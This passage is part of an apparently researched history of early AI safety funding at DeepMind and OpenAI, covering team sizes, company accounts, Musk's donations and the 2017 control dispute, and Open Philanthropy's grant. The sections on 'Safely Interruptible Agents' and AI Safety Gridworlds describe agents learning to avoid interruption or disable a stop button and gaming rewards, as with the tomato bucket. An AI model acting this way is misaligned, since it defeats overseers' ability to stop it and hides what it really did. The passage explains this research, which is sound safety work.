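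DeepMind did not publish the team's size year by year, so this estimate relies on author lists. "AI Safety Gridworlds", from November 2017, has eight authors: Leike, Miljan Martic, Krakovna, Ortega, Tom Everitt, Andrew Lefrancq, Orseau and Legg. A 2018 paper on learning rewards from people's judgements has six, including several of the same people. These lists can overstate the team's size, because Legg also helped run the company and Everitt was finishing a doctorate in Australia, or understate it, because other safety staff may have been working on different projects. A reasonable guess for the whole period is between four and perhaps a dozen people. Some of them also worked with OpenAI on the 2017 paper about learning from human preferences.

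#### Safely interruptible agents

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) is about reinforcement learning, in which a machine, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually learns to choose actions that lead to more reward. A person may sometimes have to stop it. If the agent loses reward each time, it may learn to avoid being interrupted, for instance by disabling the stop button.

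Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns more points, but when it rains a person has to carry the robot back in. Suppose sorting earns 6 points and a completed trip outside earns 10, but rain interrupts half the trips and the robot earns nothing for those. A trip outside then earns 5 points on average, so the robot learns from the interruptions to stay indoors, even though its owners wanted it to go out whenever possible.

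Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ × (the highest *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) over all possible next actions *a′*)
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), where *a′* is the action the agent actually takes next

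Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's choices, so going back inside counts as an action the robot in the rain takes. Sarsa includes that forced action in its estimate and values the trip at 5 points (with γ at 1 for simplicity). Q-learning always uses the best available action in its estimate, even if the robot was forced to take a different one, so it still values the trip at 10 points and the robot keeps going out.

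The paper defines an agent as safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns the behavior that would be best without them. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning already meets this definition under certain conditions. Sarsa meets it after a small change that makes it use the action the agent would have chosen itself. They also showed how to construct an idealized agent that could learn in any computable, deterministic environment, though no real computer could run such an agent.

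The proofs require the agent to try every action in every situation repeatedly, but a robot that is always stopped in the rain never finds out what would have happened. The method therefore lets some interruptions fail during learning, but less often over time. Such failures are acceptable for a box-sorting robot, but not for a machine whose first mistake could do serious harm. The method also doesn't cover interruptions the agent knows about in advance, such as a nightly shutdown, before which people would want it to finish or put down its work.

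#### Eight small test worlds

"AI Safety Gridworlds" turned this and other worries into tests. The team built eight environments, each a small grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. Each environment scores the agent with a reward, which it can see, and a hidden "performance function", which measures what the designers really wanted.

In one grid, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it where the agent could move it back. The reward depends only on how quickly the agent reaches the goal, but the hidden score also subtracts points for the stuck box. In another grid, the agent earns reward for watering tomatoes, but it can also raise its reward by stepping on a bucket that makes every tomato look watered, even though the plants are dry.

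The two scores divide the problems into two kinds. In specification problems, such as the box and tomato grids, the reward doesn't express what people want, so an agent can be very good at its task and still do the wrong thing. In robustness problems, the reward is right, but the agent may fail because conditions change or because something in the environment works against it. For example, an agent learns to cross a bridge over lava and then meets a grid where the bridge has moved.

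The researchers tried two of the leading learning methods of the time, A2C and Rainbow, and neither could solve the set satisfactorily. This is not very surprising for the specification problems, because the reward doesn't account for things like whether a box gets stuck. A programmer could fix each grid by adding a penalty, but the researchers wanted general methods that would work without a separate rule for every possible accident. The paper contributed a way to measure progress toward such methods but didn't offer one.

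Neither paper tested a Google product or used data from one. An agent learning to disable its button is close to the danger Omohundro described in 2008, and this problem would hardly have been urgent for a company selling advertisements. Both topics suit researchers who took AI risk seriously, several of whom worked at DeepMind by 2016, but the topics don't show who was willing to pay for the work.

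### DeepMind's accounts under Google

The payments are much easier to trace. The table takes turnover and expenses from the accounts DeepMind filed each year, starting with its *Audited Financial Statements* for 2015. DeepMind had no turnover that year, so its loss must have been close to its expenses.

| Year | Turnover | Administrative expenses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | £38.2m | – |
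| 2015 | none | £54.2m | – |
| 2016 | £40.2m | £164m | £123.5m |
| 2017 | £54.4m | £334m | £302.2m |
| 2018 | £102.8m | £568m | £470.2m |
| 2019 | £265.5m | £717m | £476.6m |

All of DeepMind's turnover came from other parts of the same corporate group. The directors describe it as technical service fees from other group companies in DeepMind's *Report and Financial Statements* (2018), and as payment for research and development in the 2019 accounts. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* also found that none of the 2016 revenue came from outside clients. City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses* lists some of what the group got in return, including lower electricity use in its data centers and a more natural voice for the Google Assistant.

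Between 2016 and 2019 these fees came to £463 million and expenses to £1,783 million, so the fees covered about a quarter of the cost. The parent company lent DeepMind much of the rest. By the end of 2018 DeepMind owed its parent £883 million and relied on a written promise of support for at least another year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes On Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. In 2019 Google's Irish subsidiary waived repayment of a £1.1 billion loan and its interest, as Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) reports. The loan, which the waiver made much like a gift, was about 27 times all the money DeepMind had raised from investors before the sale.

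Google could afford DeepMind's 2016 loss of about $162 million, which was less than 1% of the $19 billion that Quartz says Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned that year.

The safety team was a very small part of this spending. City A.M. quotes an estimate from the recruitment site eFinancialCareers that DeepMind paid about £478,000 per employee, including pensions and travel. "AI Safety Gridworlds" has eight authors, who at that rate would have cost £3.8 million a year, or about 1% of DeepMind's expenses in 2017. Staff costs were probably lower, since the estimate comes from later years and some of the eight were not full-time safety staff, but the team also needed computers and office space. Tallinn's whole investment in DeepMind, probably not much above £1 million, would have paid for such a team for about three months.

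The timing also suggests that Google paid for the safety team. The known safety hires were made in 2016, when DeepMind's expenses were triple those of 2015 and its staff costs rose from £44.2 million to £104.7 million. The company was hiring in nearly every area and could add four safety researchers without cutting other spending. No early investor had put new money into DeepMind for more than two years.

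Google, an advertising company, paid the safety team's salaries, though no customer was buying alignment research. It presumably expected DeepMind to become valuable, and may have funded safety research partly to keep DeepMind's founders and staff content. That is a much looser connection to products than the product-demand explanation claims. The accounts don't support the funder explanation either, because the money came from a company whose chief executive thought Musk's fears were sentimental.

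### Whether the investors shaped Google's terms

A supporter of the funder explanation could reply that who paid the salaries matters less than the terms on which Google paid them. If worried investors had made safety a condition of the sale, Google would have been carrying out their wishes with its own money, and a 1% shareholder could have had far more influence than his shares alone gave him.

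The founders' two conditions, a ban on military use and a board to oversee AGI, did not require Google to set up a safety team, fund one or hire anyone to work on safety. The ban restricts how the owner uses the technology, and the board has little to do until somebody is close to building AGI. Hodson's account of the agreement also concerns control over AGI. The contract may contain terms he didn't report, possibly including a clause about research staff. Without such a clause, Google could have kept every known promise and never employed a safety researcher.

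The conditions don't seem to have come from the investors either. Reporters credit the founders, and the two investors known to have acted during the sale, Musk and Nosek, tried to prevent it. The founders also had a stronger bargaining position than the investors. Google was buying a company of fewer than 100 people mainly for their abilities, so it needed Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman to stay, whereas Tallinn and Thiel were about to be paid and leave.

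At the August 2015 meeting, DeepMind had to present its plans to Musk and others who were anxious about AI. Preparing for that audience could have made its leaders take safety staff more seriously, and the first known safety work followed within a year. The timing is weak evidence, though, because Legg had wanted this research since before DeepMind existed. In 2016 DeepMind also had far more money to spend, and Google Brain and OpenAI were taking up the same problems.

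### Outside grants and the supply of researchers

DeepMind's first clearly dated safety paper, the one on interruption, had two authors, and Google paid only one of them. Orseau was a DeepMind employee. Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he held a fellowship named after the investor Alexander Tamas, so philanthropy paid for his work. He was also an associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.

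The Future of Life Institute used Musk's January 2015 donation to fund other groups working on AI. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom at Oxford for a center on AI policy, and smaller ones went to technical researchers at universities. None of the institute's 2015 grants went to DeepMind, which spent about £54 million that year and had little reason to apply for a few hundred thousand dollars.

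Donors probably had more influence on whom DeepMind could hire. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others before she joined DeepMind, and Leike came to DeepMind from a research post at the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2016 very few people had worked on problems such as safe interruption, and many of them had done so at charities or university centers funded by donations from people worried about AI. Tallinn's donations to that small field may have helped DeepMind's safety team more than his shares did, since Google could pay researchers but could not quickly train people in a subject that hardly any university taught.

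## Elon Musk's donations to OpenAI, 2016 to 2020

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between May 2016 and September 2020 and co-chaired its board until February 2018. He had owned about 3% of DeepMind but had no board seat there. At OpenAI he drafted much of the mission, influenced the legal structure and could cut off a large part of its income. His payments began before Amodei arrived in August 2016 and about ten months before Open Philanthropy announced its grant. If a safety-motivated funder paid for OpenAI's first safety researchers, it was probably Musk.

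Most of the evidence comes from the lawsuit Musk filed against OpenAI in August 2024, which made years of private emails, tax papers and notes public. Both sides chose what to present, and Musk now owns a competing company, xAI. The emails are still better evidence than the testimony because they predate the dispute.

### What Musk paid

In February 2016, Altman told Musk that OpenAI would need more money than he had budgeted because of salaries in the field and how fast Musk wanted to grow. Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, according to the exhibit list in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). That is $5 million a quarter and $60 million in total.

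Musk paid much less, approximately $38 million in total according to the January 2026 court order on FindLaw, including $12.7 million for office space. The remaining $25.3 million equals about five quarterly payments of $5 million, although the order's phrase "$5 million per quarter from 2016 to 2017" could suggest eight. Musk missed the first quarterly payment because OpenAI had no legal entity ready to receive it, and he stopped making them in August 2017.

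The Verge's list of exhibits includes gifts of $500,000 in May 2016, $5 million in mid-2016, $4.5 million in August 2016, and $5 million each in March and June 2017. Another $5 million gift in late 2016 would complete the five. Such a gift is likely because Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, was moving shares from the Musk Foundation to finance OpenAI that October and November.

In an August 2017 email, Birchall also gave yearly totals of $15.4 million for 2016 and $16 million for 2017, which conflict with the court's figures. Musk paid just under $10 million after leaving the board in February 2018, and adding that to Birchall's totals gives more than $41 million.

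The 2016 figure looks right. The first monthly lease payment was around $142,000, so $15 million in gifts and three months' rent come to $15.4 million. The 2017 figure doesn't fit, because two gifts of $5 million and twelve lease payments of $175,000 add up to only $12.1 million. Birchall may have counted a third gift that Musk then withheld. Three gifts and seven months' rent would come to $16.2 million, very close to what he wrote.

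| Period | Gifts | Rent and building costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $15.0m | $0.4m | $15.4m |
| 2017 | $10.0m | $2.1m | $12.1m |
| January and February 2018 | none | $0.3m | $0.3m |
| March 2018 to September 2020 | none | $9.9m | $9.9m |
| Total | $25.0m | $12.7m | $37.7m |

The split by year is an estimate, but it matches the court's totals for rent and for all payments. The building became more expensive, and Musk's payments after February 2018 averaged about $320,000 a month, nearly twice the 2017 rent. They may have covered more than rent. In July 2020, for example, Chris Clark of OpenAI suggested a final donation of $570,000 towards security and the landlord's building work.

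Musk has claimed larger sums. In March 2023 he posted that he had donated about $100 million, the size of the commitment Altman had suggested to him in October 2015. He has also given a figure of $50 million. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he said under oath in April 2026, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." The first claim was more than two and a half times that amount, and the second was about a third higher than it. The $38 million was a little over a quarter of the $133.2 million in contributions that OpenAI (2025) reported for 2016 to 2020, and about 4% of the $1 billion in commitments announced at launch.

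Musk told the jury that he had also contributed his ideas and reputation, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. Altman had agreed privately in a February 2023 text message to Musk: "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you" (Fortune, 2026). Altman was trying to placate a critic at the time, but he still called Musk a "critical contributor" at the trial, when he had good reason to play down Musk's part.

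### Through YC.org and the donor-advised funds

When Musk began donating, OpenAI asked him to send the money to YC.org, its fiscal sponsor. In July 2016 Birchall told Musk that the first quarterly payment had not gone out. "So I haven't sent anything to OpenAI?" Musk replied, adding that his credibility was at stake. Birchall reassured him that money had since gone through YC.org.

Musk also used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, which owned the money once he paid it in and had no legal duty to follow his advice. According to the court order, he gave through these funds after giving through YC.org, once OpenAI had its own tax exemption. But the two routes must have overlapped, because the exhibits include a $5 million grant to YC.org in mid-2016 from one of these funds, the Musk Charitable Fund. At least some of the money therefore belonged to a donor-advised fund and then to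 YC.org before it reached OpenAI.

This route also makes the accounts harder to compare. OpenAI's tax return for 2016 lists revenue of around $13 million from all sources, less than Birchall recorded for Musk alone. The rent was too small to explain the gap. YC.org may still have held some of the money at the end of the year, or may have spent it on OpenAI's behalf.

OpenAI later argued that Musk had made no cash donations to it, since YC.org and the funds owned the money when they passed it on. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, rejected this argument. Neither side could name a time when an intermediary had failed to send Musk's money to OpenAI after he told it to. Musk could also stop the payments. In August 2017 Birchall held back the usual $5 million and asked Musk whether to keep holding it, and Musk said yes.

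### What Musk wanted in 2015

Musk's emails with Altman in the six months before OpenAI's launch are the best evidence of his motives. In June 2015 Altman proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he thought was the safest way for the technology to develop. "More generally, safety should be a first-class requirement," he wrote. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

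The phrase about safety is therefore Altman's. Musk accepted it along with the rest of the plan, which included a governing group of five and pay for researchers that would not depend on what they built. His short answer shows that he didn't object to prioritizing safety, but not that he was the one who insisted on it.

In October Altman suggested that he and Musk become the first members of a Safety Board, with up to three others to follow. He called it the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous, meaning that the people who had built a system could not release it on their own. By 20 November, according to an email that OpenAI (2024) published, the plan was instead for OpenAI's bylaws to require the ordinary board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

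Both versions would have given the directors power over a finished system, but gave no one the job of finding out whether it was dangerous or how to make it less so. The directors would presumably have needed safety researchers to advise them, since Musk and Altman both had other companies to run.

Musk's replies concerned governance and structure. In October he said that governance was critical because he didn't want to fund something that turned out to be heading the wrong way. In November, before he had paid anything, he privately explained why he was willing to take time from Tesla and SpaceX. If he really believed that AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, he wrote, "then action should follow belief."

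Musk warned most often that Google would develop artificial general intelligence first. He wanted to call OpenAI "Freemind", to contrast it with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he warned his co-founders that DeepMind's chance of building a mind was rising every year, and pressed them to recruit the best people and work more urgently. That December he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that OpenAI might not catch up and that making it a nonprofit might have been a mistake.

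AI risk here means either that people might be unable to control a very capable system or that the wrong people might control it. The first danger is a reason to fund safety research, but a funder worried about the second can respond by building a rival laboratory, even one with no safety team. Musk spoke of both dangers. In April 2016 he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, that OpenAI's goal was "developing safe AGI", but most of his advice to OpenAI in these emails was about the second danger.

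In January 2016, Hassabis wrote to Musk that publishing AI methods openly was not a solution and was actually very dangerous. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything helped with recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup," apparently accepting that giving the technology to everyone could be unsafe, although he later claimed that openness was one of two conditions he had placed on his donations.

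### The dispute over control in 2017

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders believed that donations could not pay for AGI. Sutskever told Musk in July that building it might take up to $10 billion in hardware. The founders began planning a for-profit company, and Musk asked for control of it.

Under one proposal, Musk would get 51.2% of the shares, and the other three founders in the talks, Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, would get 11% each. Musk also wanted to be chief executive. In September he proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold one seat each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes.

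The rule for adding directors weakened that promise. Under Musk's proposal, all but one of the existing directors had to approve each new member. On a board of seven, two votes could block an addition, and Musk would appoint four of the directors. If his appointees voted as he wished, the board could not grow enough to end his control unless he agreed. He may well have intended to agree, but the other directors could not have forced him to.

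Brockman and Sutskever had the same concern, and on 20 September they told Musk that the structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He might decide to keep that control, they warned, once AGI was close. They wrote that because OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, it should not create a way for anyone to become a dictator.

Musk describes the episode differently. He told jurors that his majority would have shrunk quickly as investors joined, and he was the largest backer at the time. He said the others had gone back on what they had agreed and wanted a for-profit company in which they owned as many shares as possible. Brockman's private notes partly support this. In September 2017 he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, and wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon".

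OpenAI says that Musk wanted a for-profit company himself and left when he couldn't have full control. He had one registered on 15 September, five days before the talks collapsed. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract making his control temporary. Altman recalled that when the others asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children. OpenAI also says that Musk told them on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. No published email confirms either conversation, and both accounts come from people Musk was suing.

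Both accounts are consistent with a real fear of AI. Someone who believes that AGI could destroy humanity, and who trusts his own judgement more than other people's, has a reason to want control of it. His co-founders, who shared the fear, had an equally good reason to refuse. The documents support OpenAI's account of the terms Musk asked for, as well as his suspicion that the others were also thinking about money.

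#### The Tesla proposal

Musk then proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Andrej Karpathy, whom he had hired from OpenAI to work on Tesla's self-driving cars, wrote in early 2018 that OpenAI was burning cash and could not compete seriously with Google. He thought its most promising option was to help Tesla develop self-driving cars and use the extra revenue to fund AI research. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever and said that Tesla offered the only hope of matching Google, though even then the chance was small. OpenAI says the plan included an initial budget of $1 billion.

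Brockman and Sutskever had already objected to using Tesla because its managers' duty to earn money for shareholders could conflict with OpenAI's mission. At the trial, Musk agreed that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI carried that risk too. His Tesla plan would have meant accepting the same risk to keep up with Google.

In 2018, Musk's written explanations for leaving OpenAI also concerned Google. In November, he told Gabe Newell of the video game company Valve that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to gather enough resources to be a counterweight to DeepMind. In December, he wrote that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of mattering was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. In court, he put more weight on his loss of trust in the other founders. He may have had both reasons, but he didn't tell Newell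 or his co-founders that OpenAI was neglecting safety research.

### Withholding the money and leaving

Musk's donations gave him influence mainly because he could stop them. He withheld the quarterly gift in August 2017, during the talks. After the message from Brockman and Sutskever on 20 September, he told the founders either to leave and do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would pay nothing more until they had made "a firm commitment to stay".

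It worked at first. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent word that he would like to continue with it. In November Brockman and Sutskever presented Musk with ways to raise more charitable money. But Brockman's notes from that month show how little the assurances were worth. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B Corp in this sense is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.)

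Musk withheld his quarterly gifts of $5 million to influence OpenAI's structure, and he never resumed them. OpenAI still created its for-profit arm in March 2019. The delay was about eighteen months at most, and some of it would have happened without him, since OpenAI also needed time to find investors.

Musk left the board on 20 February 2018, though OpenAI's lawyers give the date as 21 February. He agreed to go on donating and advising. Altman testified that the departure affected OpenAI "up and down" and made people wonder how it would raise money. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and also advised OpenAI, remained a source of information for him. When she asked whether to distance herself from OpenAI, he told her to stay "close and friendly", but added that he would try to move three or four people from there to Tesla. He had already been competing with OpenAI for researchers while he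 was one of its main donors. He had recruited Karpathy, and in October 2017 he had told a Neuralink co-founder to feel free to hire OpenAI's staff.

Musk's rent payments continued for another two and a half years, but they are weak evidence that he still supported OpenAI's work. He was personally responsible for the lease on its San Francisco offices, the Pioneer Building, so he would probably still have owed the landlord if he had stopped the payments to OpenAI. In June 2016 he had Altman's name removed from the lease because he wanted the building to belong to the Musk Foundation and to house his company Neuralink as well. Neuralink used some of the space, and in 2018 the two companies argued over how much it should pay OpenAI for its share of the costs.

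Musk had much less influence over OpenAI after he left the board. Altman sent him the terms of the for-profit arm in August 2018, but Musk ignored them. Altman sent him a draft announcement in March 2019. After press reports about the new company that month, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it.

### What Musk asked about safety research

OpenAI had 52 employees in 2016, and its tax return for that year lists building its safety team among its achievements. Musk provided so much of OpenAI's funding that year that his donations almost certainly paid part of the first safety researchers' salaries.

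In June 2017 Sutskever began sending Musk updates every two weeks, partly so that OpenAI could make better use of his visits. Musk doesn't seem to have asked for them. The first update covered computing power, the video game Dota 2, robotics, and systems that learn by competing against copies of themselves. It had no section on safety, although OpenAI's researchers were working with DeepMind's on learning from human preferences that year. Musk called it a great update. The next day he asked for the cheapest way to make sure that computing power would not hold OpenAI back.

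A month later Sutskever sent him a list of what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI". The four items were the best AI results each year, more processors, more staff and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. Safety research was not on the list, and the closest thing to it in the message was a note on defending image-recognition systems against adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that the software misreads them. Sutskever expected to solve that problem completely by the end of August.

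OpenAI chose which emails to publish and redacted parts of them, so Musk may have asked about safety in the withheld text or on his visits. A message from Brockman on 31 January 2018 suggests that Musk cared about it. Brockman, who was trying to keep Musk involved, wrote that it doesn't matter who wins the race if everyone dies. He promised increasing work on safety and control, unlike the "fig leaf" that Musk had seen elsewhere. Musk had evidently complained that other laboratories' safety efforts were for show, as he had about Google's ethics board.

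In the same message Brockman claimed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. He asked Musk to support an expansion from about 100 people at the end of 2018 to 900 at the end of 2020, but did not say how many would work on safety. Brockman must have thought that a promise of more safety work would appeal to Musk, which suggests that Musk's opinions had some effect on OpenAI's plans even without a formal demand. But the promise did not persuade Musk to start paying again or to stay, and he resigned three weeks after the message.

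### Conditions on the money

In his deposition, Musk named two conditions on his gifts: OpenAI would be open source, meaning that it would share its technology freely, and it would remain a nonprofit. He does not claim to have set any condition about safety staff.

OpenAI denies that Musk's donations carried any such conditions. Its lawyers pointed out that its tax filings and audited accounts reported no gifts with such restrictions, and that Musk had access to them and did not object. They also argued that the intermediaries' rules prevented him from imposing binding conditions. The surviving paperwork mostly describes the purpose of the donations in general terms. The mid-2016 grant to YC.org was for the "OpenAI Artificial Intelligence Research Program", and the payments from 2017 to 2020 include monthly ones for "general support".

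Musk's emails give mixed evidence on whether he required OpenAI to be a nonprofit. In November 2015 he first suggested an independent nonprofit, then wrote that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. In September 2017 he was preparing to set up the for-profit company he had promised Brockman and Sutskever, but according to the court order he insisted throughout those talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". In March 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, assumed that the big donors had wanted an open project, and doubted that they had paid to bring researchers together just so OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

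OpenAI's founding documents contained no safety condition either. The original certificate of incorporation stated that OpenAI's specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It also stated that the results would benefit the public and that OpenAI would seek to share the technology openly "when applicable". The Verge dates a version with a clause about safe development to December 2015, but the judge and OpenAI's lawyers both quote the version without that clause from that month. OpenAI's lawyers date the version with the clause to an amendment in April 2020.

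American donors can set much tighter terms. In a California case that the judge discussed, a foundation had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. If the university broke the conditions, the money would go to another of the state's medical schools. The university took the money but did not appoint a qualified professor, and the court allowed the foundation to sue. Musk could have tried something similar, such as funding a head of safety research at OpenAI on the condition that the money would go to Berkeley if the post stayed empty. Donor-advised funds would have made that harder, but he could have given the money directly.

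#### How the lawsuit ended

The court never decided whether Musk's gifts had conditions. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss his main claims against OpenAI, because the two sides disagreed about facts that a jury would have to settle. The trial began in late April. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that in closing arguments OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued against the idea that old donations came with permanent conditions.

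On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. For his claims to be on time, the harm he alleged had to have occurred after 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 or 14 November 2021, depending on the claim, according to The American Bazaar. The verdict form in The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not decide whether his accusations were true. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict.

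Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) still described this as a vow. That month xAI appealed in a separate lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Musk's delay may be procedural, because the judge had set other claims aside for a second phase and a party usually has to wait for a final judgment before appealing.

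### The gift to the Future of Life Institute

Unlike his donations to OpenAI, Musk's $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015 was restricted to research on keeping AI safe and beneficial, and an organization outside the AI laboratories chose the recipients. None of the money could pay for a safety team at DeepMind or OpenAI.

The $38 million he gave OpenAI would have bought as much safety research only if about 26% of it paid for safety work. In 2016, that share would have been 13 or 14 of OpenAI's 52 employees, which seems far too many for a team that was just starting. OpenAI's donors could not check, because it did not publish a breakdown of its spending.

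Musk's decision not to require that OpenAI spend his donations on safety research is also harder to explain as an oversight because he had paid specifically for such research less than a year before OpenAI launched. He probably saw no need to earmark the money because he thought of the whole laboratory as protection against Google. On that view, computing power and star researchers served safety as much as a safety team did. He left Altman, Brockman and Sutskever to decide how many people should work on controlling the systems they built.

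## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant and board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a general support grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Musk's gifts had left OpenAI almost as free to choose how to spend the money, but under this grant Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would also join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. No earlier backer of DeepMind or OpenAI is known to have had a standing duty to oversee safety research.

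### The donors and their adviser

Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky left a hedge fund in 2007 to start GiveWell with his colleague Elie Hassenfeld. A few years later they met Tuna and Moskovitz, who wanted to give away billions of dollars over their lifetimes and could find little research on how to do it well. The project that GiveWell set up to advise them grew into Open Philanthropy, a partnership with the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving.

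In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky said GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had in some ways opposite philosophies. GiveWell recommended charities with strong evidence behind them, while Open Philanthropy looked for risky projects, often with very long time horizons, that no other funder could support. Open Philanthropy was giving $100 million to $200 million a year. Some of that went towards preventing global catastrophes, because Karnofsky thought neither governments nor companies had much incentive to worry about very unlikely disasters.

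Karnofsky was slow to accept that he could do anything about the problem of AI. In 2014, three years after his debate with Tallinn, he was still saying that he could see how to do good in Africa but not how to influence the far future. He explained his change of mind in an early 2023 interview, Patel's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He had kept studying the subject and had learned of research that might reduce the danger. AI had also advanced so much since 2014 that he could imagine existing methods leading to extremely powerful systems if they were scaled up.

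Open Philanthropy gave concern about AI risk as its reason for the grant. It had no obvious financial motive, since Moskovitz and Tuna could not profit from a gift to a nonprofit.

According to The Verge, when Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk in June 2015, he suggested Moskovitz as one of its five governors, alongside himself, Musk, Bill Gates and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Moskovitz did not join the board, and his money reached OpenAI through Karnofsky almost two years after Altman's proposal.

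### OpenAI's request for safety money

OpenAI asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy answered with its wider offer. Open Philanthropy's staff then visited OpenAI's office, talked to its leaders, and consulted their own technical advisers and several other organizations, including AI labs and safety groups.

OpenAI's request supports the funder explanation in one respect: OpenAI had nothing to sell and no customer had given it a reason to study AI risk, but it asked a funder known to worry about that risk for money to study it. However, fundraisers often ask foundations to support work they already like to fund, and OpenAI might have paid for the same research with other money. The grant also came too late to explain why OpenAI first took an interest in safety.

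If Open Philanthropy had agreed to OpenAI's request, it would be much easier to say what its grant paid for. If it had earmarked the full $30 million for safety, OpenAI would have had to spend at least $10 million a year on safety research, and anyone could have compared that figure with the size of the team. It's unclear how much OpenAI had asked for, and a team of a few researchers might not have been able to use $10 million a year.

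The grant's terms let OpenAI spend the money on salaries for safety staff or on computers for training an AI to play Dota 2. Open Philanthropy gave up funding specific work that it could have checked, in return for a chance to influence the whole laboratory. To judge whether it succeeded, we need to know what Karnofsky changed as a director as well as whom OpenAI hired.

### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a place inside OpenAI

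Open Philanthropy's published reasoning began with transformative AI, its term for AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It expected AI progress to be good for society overall, but it worried about accidents and deliberate misuse. It therefore wanted to become closely involved with an industry lab that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Relying largely on its technical advisers, it concluded that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted this description. A third company, Vicarious, might have qualified, but it published too little about its work for Open Philanthropy to be confident.

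Open Philanthropy was worried about powerful AI, but it had several reasons to support a laboratory that was building it. Safety researchers would need good places to work, and industry might become more important than universities as AI progressed. If a leading laboratory took the danger seriously, other researchers would be more likely to see safety as a respectable subject and a possible career. And if transformative AI seemed close, the leading laboratories would help shape the discussion of what governments should do.

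Open Philanthropy said that OpenAI's leaders shared its values, that both organizations were in San Francisco, and that some of their staff already knew each other. It did not mention that an outside donor could hardly have obtained a seat on DeepMind's board, because DeepMind belonged to Google.

Open Philanthropy also saw an advantage in having started from different assumptions than OpenAI. At its launch OpenAI had emphasized making AI safer by distributing it widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might be right, but that laboratories might instead need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. Its sources included the Slate Star Codex essay "Should AI Be Open?". Hassabis had pointed Musk to the same essay in his January 2016 message, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of the founders' correspondence. By March 2017 OpenAI had published material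 closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

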